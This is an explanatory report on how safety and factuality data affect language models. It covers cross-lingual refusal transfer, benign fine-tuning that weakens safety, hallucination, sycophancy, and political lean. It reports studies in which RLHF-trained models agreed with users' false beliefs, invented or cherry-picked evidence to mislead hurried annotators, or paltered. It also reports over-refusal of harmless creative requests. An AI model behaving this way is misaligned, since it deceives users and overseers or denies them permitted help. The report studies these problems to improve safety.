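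Localised prompts gave nearly the same results as literal ones. Their difference vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The weak signal therefore seems to come mainly from the language rather than from cultural references. But both prompts in each pair made the same request, and the researchers subtracted the same safe average from both, which would produce some of this similarity anyway.

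Oppong and colleagues claim only a correlation between the weak signal and unsafe behaviour, because they observed the models without changing them. To show cause, they could copy the activations from an English prompt into the model while it processes the Twi version and see whether it starts to refuse. The models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts. They also had no explicit safety training in African languages. Ideally, the researchers would have included a language with a moderate amount of text and its own safety training, but they say no model of this size offers one.

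The study's behavioural results are a further reason for caution. The models' average probability of starting a standard refusal was just under 4 per cent for Hausa and 0.2 per cent for Swahili, even though Hausa had almost no English signal in any model and Swahili had the strongest in the study. The internal measure is therefore a poor guide to which language a model will refuse in more often. The probabilities are also hard to interpret, since a model can refuse in words that the researchers didn't include.

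The two studies are easier to reconcile if languages share a refusal mechanism that some prompts fail to activate. Before estimating the directions, the 14-language study discarded the harmful prompts that scored low for refusal in each language. This is reasonable for studying what happens when a model refuses, but it excludes many of the failures that matter to users.

### Why English training may not be enough

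Two experiments tested training on English safety data more directly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset for refusal training in 12 European languages. Each language has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test examples, 100 for each of 14 kinds of hazard. The researchers put all versions of a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so a model couldn't learn a test prompt from its translation.

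One study used DPO to restore refusals in abliterated versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which gave unsafe answers at high rates in every language tested. English-only training did not guarantee safety in the other languages, while multilingual training improved safety without reducing general performance. These models had been through safety training before abliteration, so teaching them to refuse again may be easier than teaching a model with no earlier safety training.

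Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. One version also learned from 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples and the other from 20,000 English safety examples. On alarming but harmless questions, the judge preferred the version without safety data 58 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent on average in four other languages. The researchers left out Korean because the models often wrote broken text. The English safety data thus had different effects in English and in the other languages. The comparison doesn't measure how often either version answered harmful requests.

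Imbalance in pretraining data is the most common explanation for weak transfer. According to a study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in pretraining. A model trained on little Twi text may not identify a request as being about a weapon, so the request won't trigger what the model learned about weapons in English. Splitting unfamiliar words into many tokens makes their meaning even harder to recover.

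But some failures happen even when the model understands the request. In one of Oppong and colleagues' examples, Mistral wrote a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful prompt. This fits a second explanation, that the model learned to refuse in response to English representations of harm. A prompt in another language may then get an accurate answer without activating the refusal direction.

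The reward model may also score answers less accurately in some languages. Under the RLHF formula from earlier, perfect training multiplies the odds of a safe answer against an unsafe one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores. As an invented example, suppose the gap is 0.5 in English but only 0.1 in Hausa, because the reward model is less accurate in Hausa. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 148 in English and by 2.7 in Hausa.

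The evidence for this third explanation is indirect. GPT-4 missed about half the harmful answers that native speakers found in the Aya experiment, and a reward model with the same weakness would give too little signal. However, Oppong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which English preference training and reward models improved refusals in other languages. They note that these studies mostly used literal translations and languages with moderate or large amounts of text.

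### Harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training

A model that is safe in several languages can become less safe when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues tested this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) with 1,000 harmless examples, which they wrote with a language model and checked for safety-related content. They translated the examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on one language at a time. They evaluated 357 models, counting repeated runs and different settings.

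The safety test had 440 harmful prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of English prompts each complied with before fine-tuning and after one pass through the examples in each language.

| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
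| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

The effect of safety fine-tuning depended on both the fine-tuning language and the test language. After training on Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful prompts in English, but its compliance rate in Hindi fell from 23.0 to 13.7 per cent. The larger Gemma-3-4B barely changed in English after English fine-tuning. After Portuguese fine-tuning, it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before, an increase that testing only in English would not have revealed.

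But lower compliance isn't always an improvement. The small Qwen model also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, so it may simply have become worse at responding. The researchers also used strong training settings. With gentler ones, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English still rose, but only to between 37 and 45 per cent. Native speakers judged 17 per cent of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent in any other language.

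General ability was a poor predictor of compliance, which sometimes rose while a model's score on a knowledge test stayed the same or fell. The size of the change in a model's activations was also unreliable. In five of the six models, English fine-tuning changed the activations most but often left compliance closest to where it started. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing in several languages after fine-tuning, including the one used for training. Their main results don't show how much a larger model would change, or whether mixing in some safety examples would prevent the damage.

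### Why some studies find transfer and others don't

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Swahili prompts retained 27 per cent of the English signal in Llama, but the value was negative in Mistral, so the language alone can't account for the result. In Yoon and colleagues' study, the large Gemma and Qwen2.5 models were about equally protected in most of the six languages. Researchers who test a single model could easily mistake an effect of its training for a general rule.

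Vietnamese and Arabic have far less text online than English, but much more than Twi. Compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning is not always highest in a low-resource language. In the two 1-billion-parameter models from the Gemma and Llama families, compliance in the fine-tuning language rose proportionally more for languages with more text online. A weak model may fail to comply with a harmful request in Irish because it can't write a useful answer.

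The studies also use different tests for transfer. A shared refusal direction shows that the same mechanism can work in two languages, but a safety evaluation is needed to measure how often harmful prompts activate it. A model can also give unsafe answers equally often in different languages but be less helpful in some of them, as Gemma-3-27B is. A developer therefore needs to test each language with harmful prompts, alarming but harmless questions, and ordinary requests.

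### Using a model's English safeguards to teach other languages

Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own behaviour, is meant to strengthen transfer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* describes a version that needs translated prompts but no example answers in any language. One copy of the model acts as the teacher and another as the student. The student is given only a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali. The teacher is given the Bengali prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. This lets the teacher use safeguards that the Bengali prompt alone might not activate.

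In one variant, the student writes an answer, and both copies assign probabilities to every possible next token at each step. In the other, the teacher writes the answer. Training changes only the student, to bring its probabilities p(S) closer to the teacher's p(T). For each token, the loss is

w × Σ p(S) log(p(S)/p(T))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero when the two copies agree. The weight w is large when the teacher is confident about the next token and the student gives that token a low probability. For example, if the teacher's confidence score is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If the student's probability is 0.95 instead, the weight is 0.045. The method then rescales the weights over the whole answer. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where the student is likely to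 depart from a refusal the teacher is confident in.

The researchers trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested on harmful prompts from a different dataset in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o classified as unsafe or invalid. The self-distillation results are for the variant where the student model generates the answers. Swahili was not a training language.

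| Method | Llama-3-8B, all ten | Llama-3-8B, Swahili | Qwen3-8B, all ten | Qwen3-8B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.2 | 69.5 | 21.7 | 94.9 |
| SFT | 8.5 | 50.8 | 17.1 | 96.2 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 53.3 | 19.5 | 94.9 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 67.6 |

The drop for Llama in Swahili is strong evidence that safety training can transfer to a language missing from the training prompts. Qwen still did badly in Swahili, but mostly because it couldn't write a usable answer. When the teacher wrote the training answers, 63.8 per cent of Qwen's Swahili answers failed the test. That total combines the 57.1 per cent that were invalid with the 6.7 per cent that were unsafe, so it makes a language problem look like a safety problem.

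Self-distillation also preserved general ability better than SFT. Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48 with self-distillation but fell to 18 with SFT. The teacher needed both the English prompt and the instruction to reason in English. With only one of them, between 7 and 8 per cent of Llama's answers were unsafe or invalid, compared with 2 per cent when the teacher had both. When the teacher was given an example refusal to copy, the figure was nearly 12 per cent, and general ability suffered about as much as it did with SFT.

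The researchers estimate that producing answers costs $650 for SFT, $1,200 for preference methods and nothing for self-distillation. Developers still have to pay for translating the prompts and for computing time, and self-distillation requires a model that is already safe in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment that used refusals from a stronger model instead. This raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals the student model learned from were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the damage.

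The main safety tests for self-distillation used harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the model began to refuse harmless questions. Yoon and colleagues' results are a reason to check for this separately in each language. Self-distillation is also unlikely to teach a model about local harms that its English safeguards don't cover, such as the Russian slur that a translator can mistake for a first name. Native speakers would still have to find prompts that involve these harms and show the model how to answer them.

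## How annotation affects factual accuracy

Safety data can also change a model's factual accuracy, the share of its checkable claims that are true. If demonstrations contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, SFT trains it to make claims it has no basis for. If annotators choose answers that look true but aren't, preference training makes such answers more likely. Both can lead the model to hallucinate, or make plausible but false claims.

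### Demonstrations with unfamiliar facts

An annotator might write a short biography of an obscure chemist and give her year of birth as 1887. If the pretrained model has no information about her, it might give "1887" a very low probability, so the SFT loss is high. Training can reduce this loss by storing the year in the model. It can also make the model more likely to state a year confidently after any question of this kind, and the model may then guess when a user asks about someone else.

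Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They used short questions with one right answer, such as who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. About 36 per cent of the facts were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

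The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, its accuracy was 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned both, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8 per cent. A simple formula fitted the results across all the training sets:

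accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the corresponding share of unknown facts. Learning unknown facts that make up half of the set (u = 0.5) therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the drop from 43.0 to 38.8.

Some of the lost accuracy was on questions that the original model had answered reliably. On these, a model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6 per cent right at its best stopping point but 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that were absent from training.

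Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but a real dataset covers many tasks, and the best stopping point may differ between them. Leaving out the unknown facts also worked. Training only on the facts the model knew most reliably gave an accuracy of 40.5 per cent, lower than the 43.6 per cent from training on facts it got right only some of the time.

### What a model falls back on

The effect of unfamiliar examples also depends on the answers they contain. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, so it learns the single response that gives the lowest average loss across them. When a user later asks about something unfamiliar, the model defaults to that response.

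Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first copy, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second copy's moved towards B and C.

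In an experiment with open trivia questions, researchers replaced the answers to training questions unfamiliar to the model with "I don't know". After training, the model gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained another copy with just as many "I don't know" answers, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions, and its replies did not vary with familiarity. Admissions of ignorance therefore have to be paired with questions that the particular model can't answer, and an annotator can't know which those are unless the developer tests the model first.

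### Guessing or forgetting?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment on three newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other facts it had known reliably rose to 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high. The other models showed the same pattern.

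Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a learned habit of guessing explains why training on new facts lowers accuracy. They invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes as names. After training on a million of these facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the fall was 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for codes, and mixtures of the two gave results in between. A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

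The evidence for interference is good, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model might learn to guess about codes without extending the habit to real cities, because the two look so different. The studies also measured different errors, and fine-tuning could easily cause both. Kaplan and colleagues counted mistakes on questions the model used to answer correctly, while Kang and colleagues looked at what happens as questions become unfamiliar.

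If interference is the problem, a developer can change the training method as well as the data. Kaplan and colleagues tried updating only the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different places in a text. The model learned the question format and stayed 93 per cent accurate on old facts, but it learned only 1 per cent of the new ones. They also tried a form of self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

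Self-distillation and training only the attention layers also reduced forgetting on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A Llama model used as a judge ranked the answers from self-distillation slightly above those from standard SFT, and the answers from attention-only training slightly below both.

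### Unknown claims in human-written answers

A demonstration usually contains many claims, and a model may know only some of them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 3,468 English examples from OpenAssistant, the dataset written by volunteers. GPT-5-mini split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base then answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it.

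By this test, the model knew 79 per cent of the claims that required knowledge. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left. Becker and colleagues compared this method, which they call Recall Rewrite, with three others: training on the pretrained model's own answers, on its own answers after a check against Wikipedia, and on the volunteers' answers without the claims that the model had given a low probability.

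Tests of the fine-tuned models covered 500 varied subjects, such as companies and places, and 500 biographies. The table shows the number of refusals and, for the other responses, the percentage of claims that the evidence supported.

| Training answers | Varied subjects: supported | Refusals | Biographies: supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' answers, unchanged | 76.6 | 2 | 36.0 | 4 |
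| Model's own answers | 73.0 | 6 | 34.0 | 6 |
| Model's own answers, checked | 80.1 | 1 | 42.3 | 6 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 81.2 | 0 | 45.1 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 55 | 56.2 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the most accurate answers, but the model refused to write half the biographies. The figures imply that false or unsupported claims fell by 78 per cent, from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by 49 per cent, from 5,061 to 2,561. The biographies it did write contained roughly ten supported claims each, about as many as before, and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. Part of this improvement comes from skipping the most obscure people.

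To check the cause, the researchers varied only the share of known claims in the training data and kept the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When all the training claims were known, 51.8 per cent of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5 per cent when half were known and 39.1 per cent when none were. Partly cleaning a dataset may therefore bring little benefit. The model trained only on known claims also refused 214 biographies, compared with 4 for the model trained only on unknown claims. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation that a model defaults to refusing if the only unfamiliar examples in its training are refusals.

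Filtering every claim in an answer with ten claims that require knowledge takes 50 questions, 100 answers from the pretrained model and 100 comparisons. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an approach that takes less work and also reduces hallucination, which is to add a small number of known facts late in training. Some developers already match fine-tuning data to the model's existing knowledge. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 3.

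### How an overall score can reward a false date

Preference comparisons can make a model less accurate even if it has learned every fact involved. Suppose a user asks when West Germany took the drug thalidomide off the market. Answer A is "I think it was late 1961, about four years after it went on sale." Answer B is "West Germany withdrew thalidomide in 1959, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The scandal led many countries to tighten their rules on testing drugs." A is correct but hesitant. B is clearer and more informative, but its date is wrong.

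If 70 of 100 annotators prefer B overall, and 90 of 100 who look up the date rate A as more accurate (invented figures), the Bradley–Terry gaps r(A) − r(B) are

overall: ln(30/70) = −0.85

accuracy: ln(90/10) = 2.20

Training on the overall choice makes the model more likely to produce B, including both its fluent style and its false date. Training on the accuracy score makes A more likely instead.

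With both scores, the developer can choose a weight w for accuracy. The combined gap is 2.20w − 0.85(1 − w), which favours A when w is above 0.28. As with helpfulness and harmlessness, the overall choice alone doesn't record why annotators preferred B.

### Confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors affect overall scores. One group of annotators marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and another rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

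The researchers then had five models answer prompts in different styles, including a cautious one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Annotators looked for errors again, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style of answer | Annotators | Researchers |
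|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Annotators found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five styles tested, each of the researchers' figures comes from about 60 answers, so chance could partly explain the differences between those figures. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large to be due to chance alone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong.

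More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found some signs that RLHF increases assertiveness. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. The models differed in many other ways, though, and all are from 2023.

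### Agreeing with the user

Annotators may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. This preference can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users at the expense of the truth. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that annotators in Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and that training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

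*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the average rate at which a model agrees with the user on prompts that imply a false belief. The definition excludes prompts where the user is right, because agreeing is then correct.

A small bias in the comparisons can have a large effect. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that accepts a user's mistake to one that corrects it, and the starting model accepts the mistake 20 per cent of the time (invented figures). With β at 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of accepting it by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, so the model would accept the mistake 65 per cent of the time.

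The same problem arises if a developer leaves the model unchanged but generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of accepting the mistake, and the reward model always scores answers that accept it highest, the chance that the top-scoring of eight answers accepts the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. Annotators' comparisons may not have been the cause, because companies also use other signals, such as feedback from users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 experiment in which some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time.

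A developer can check whether annotators favor answers that agree with the user by showing them the same pair of answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. If annotators choose the more agreeable answer more often when they can see the opinion, they are probably rewarding agreement. For a factual question, the developer could then hide the opinion while annotators judge accuracy.

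### Annotators who run out of time

Annotators don't always have enough time to find a model's errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such errors more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five annotators had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

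The question-answering experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because annotators usually wrote only a few simple tests themselves. The table shows the changes after RLHF in percentage points, and the percentage of annotators' verdicts that were wrong before and after.

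| Task and reward | Rise in answers annotators accepted | Rise in wrong answers they accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 | 24.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 23.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 18.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

Training hardly increased how often the models' answers were correct. With the first reward model, annotators did worse than chance. According to the paper, the trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

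However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training made the experiment unrealistic. The training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. A model in that position can only guess and argue persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these bugs in one of the question-answering experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

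The tests with people were not repeated, and the programming model was not retrained. A developer can normally give the model the full text, though the flawed version arguably resembles real annotation, because hurried annotators don't read the whole source either. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people accept convincing wrong answers when they have little time, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

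More recently, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar effect, with RLHF raising the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Ratings can therefore improve while a model becomes less honest, although it can become more misleading without making more false claims.

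### Experts, search tools and more time

Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20 per cent of normal answers, while annotators found them in 4 per cent, which suggests that careful checking makes a big difference. The annotators were supposed to use Wikipedia or Google, so permission to search is evidently not enough. They also earned a fixed 60 pence per pair of answers instead of an hourly rate, so they had a reason to rush. A developer could ask annotators to link to the source behind each verdict.

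Time also matters. The stories in the question-answering experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes 15 minutes, but the annotators had only three. The correct answers came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. None of these studies varied expertise, search tools and time separately, so they can't show which would improve accuracy most for the money.

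Annotators can be asked to check an answer for specific errors before rating it overall. The overall scores of annotators who did this depended more on those errors than the scores of annotators who gave only an overall rating. But asking about errors separately doesn't make the judgments fully independent. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators marked these as factually wrong more often than they should have. Annotators apparently expect an answer that is bad in one way to be bad in others. Having one person check the facts and another choose the better answer would probably help.

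### Checking claims automatically

A program can also check an answer by splitting it into separate claims, searching for evidence and having a model judge whether the evidence supports each claim. To make preference data for DPO, a developer can generate two answers to the same prompt, check both, and use the more accurate one as the chosen answer. Becker and colleagues describe this kind of preference training as a complement to their own method, but did not test the two together.

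The scoring rule affects what the model learns. If an answer's score is the share of its claims that are true, one safe sentence scores higher than a detailed answer with 19 true claims and one false one. Kang and colleagues instead gave 2 points for each true claim and took away 3 for each false one. The correct answer about thalidomide gets 4 points for its two true claims. The answer with the false date gets 1 point for two true claims and one false one, but with two more true claims it would get 5 and outscore the correct answer. A developer who never wants to accept a wrong date in medical advice would need a larger penalty.

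Automatic checking was too slow to use throughout reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues used it to train a reward model based on Llama 2. They first trained the reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, some of which contained true claims that Llama 2 couldn't recognise as true. The reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, whether or not they were true. The researchers then trained a new reward model on Llama 2's own answers. Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the new reward model learned to give such claims low scores.

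They used both reward models to train Llama 2 to write biographies and summarise plots. For biographies, 47 per cent of claims were true after SFT, 53 per cent after reinforcement learning with the first reward model, and 64 per cent with the second. For plots, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 per cent. With the second reward model, the number of true claims stayed about the same or rose, so the improvement did not come simply from shorter answers. The same problem could arise with human ratings. If annotators reward true but obscure claims from a stronger model, a weaker reward model may learn to score any obscure-sounding claim highly.

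### Admitting ignorance

Claim-by-claim checks penalise false claims, but a model also needs a way to respond when it doesn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues changed the training answers to "I don't know" for questions the model couldn't already answer. The model then answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, compared with 43.0 per cent when it answered everything. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 per cent, and correct answers fell from 43 to 36 per cent. The benefit lasted through 50 passes over the training data. Whether having fewer wrong answers is worth losing some correct ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

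Becker and colleagues found similar drawbacks. With their method, the model refused 66 per cent of questions about invented concepts, up from 44 per cent, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79 to 71 per cent. In a separate instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. This looks like over-refusal, and a model that learns from both safety refusals and admissions of ignorance could refuse harmless requests for either reason. Annotators should therefore use distinct wording for "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" so that the developer can measure them separately.

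How a developer scores guesses also matters. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whom Becker and colleagues cite, argue that common training and evaluation methods reward answers given under uncertainty and penalise admitting it. Suppose a correct answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

ap − b(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b* points, a guess with probability *p* of being correct has a positive expected score only when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). On an ordinary test with 1 point for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, the threshold is 0, so the best strategy is always to guess. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, the threshold is 0.6.

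Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test how the score for "I don't know" affects a model's answers. When "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer −3, the model increasingly admitted ignorance as questions became less familiar. When both scored −3, it guessed instead. Similarly, if annotation guidelines treat every "I don't know" as unhelpful, annotators will give it a low score and the model will learn to guess.

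### Accuracy in other languages

The main experiments on these remedies used English data, so they don't show how well the methods work in other languages. The dangerous advice about household products in Hausa suggests that accuracy can be worse in those languages. Safety training can also damage knowledge in several languages at once, as SFT did in the earlier experiment on multilingual self-distillation.

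Differences in accuracy between languages are hard to measure where reference sources are scarce. Becker and colleagues' biography test relies on each person's Wikipedia page, and many people have no page in a smaller language. For their other test, they search the web because about half the subjects have no Wikipedia page. They leave a claim out of the score when the checker can't settle it. This is reasonable if such claims are rare, but it makes the score unreliable if they are common. In a hypothetical example, a checker working in Hausa finds 30 of 100 claims true and 10 false, and can't settle the other 60. The reported accuracy would be 75 per cent, while the real figure could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

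A developer should report the share of unsettled claims and have local experts check a random sample of them. Sources in other languages can fill some gaps, but they often lack local facts and may contradict local sources when states dispute a fact. Asking a model the same question in two languages is an easy way to find errors, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, though matching answers can also be wrong.

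None of the experiments above tested whether factuality training in English carries over to other languages. It may not, because a model may recall a fact in English but not in Twi. A demonstration that is safe in English could then contain an unfamiliar fact when translated. Developers could run the recall questions from Becker and colleagues in each language, but where the model recalls little, the filter would remove most of the answer and leave many refusals. For those languages, it may be better to teach the model to look up sources than to train it on the facts it recalls.

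A developer could test transfer directly by training a model on English factuality data and asking it the same questions in several languages before and after training. The test should count correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately. If wrong answers in Twi fell only because the model had stopped answering, accuracy would look better while Twi speakers got less help.

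## Political and other contested questions

Informed people disagree about whether abortion should be legal because they hold different values, so accurate facts are not enough to answer a user who asks about it. Other questions have become political although the evidence is clear, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. Who owns the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea depends on which government's claim one accepts.

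Annotators need different instructions for questions about abortion, climate change and the Spratly Islands. On abortion, they should judge whether an answer presents each side's case in a way that side would accept, whatever their own views. On climate change, they should check the answer against the evidence. The answer can mention that the public is divided, but it shouldn't imply that scientists are. On the Spratlys, a good answer reports who claims the islands and who occupies them. Telling annotators only to "be balanced" would produce a misleading answer about climate change, while telling them only to "state the facts" would make them choose one country's version of the facts about the islands.

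Many questions that people ask involve both facts and values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from Reddit, including whether a pollution tax wouldn't be "the best option to mitigate climate change". Answering that takes evidence about whether such a tax cuts emissions and a value judgment about whether the cut is worth higher prices. Annotators could mark the factual and value parts of a question before they judge an answer. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes over facts are about which sources to trust, so even this sorting will cause arguments. The developer should therefore write down which facts it treats as settled, and why, so that others can object.

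### Political lean in the training data

A model's political lean may come from its annotators, but the model has also learned from a huge amount of text they never saw. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of data from both stages of training. In the September 2026 version, they sampled English documents from the training data of three open models and had two language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

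| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

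Fine-tuning data contains less political text than pretraining data, but that text is more skewed to the left. In a test on news articles, the classifier used to measure this missed 41 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 25 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so the real skew could be larger. It also labelled 14 per cent of the neutral articles as political. The data probably does lean left, though, because Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of their publishers and found a left skew in the three pretraining datasets for which they had this information.

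These figures count every document, whoever or whatever wrote it, so they don't measure annotators' opinions. The DPO ratio is particularly hard to interpret, because a pair of answers that lean left equally doesn't push the model in either direction. The effect depends on how often annotators chose the more left-leaning answer, which a count of documents can't show.

A developer could check its own fine-tuning data by hand. The SFT sample of about 145,000 documents included 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning ones. Reading these 3,812 documents at two minutes each would take about 127 hours, which is feasible for a team with readers from the left and the right.

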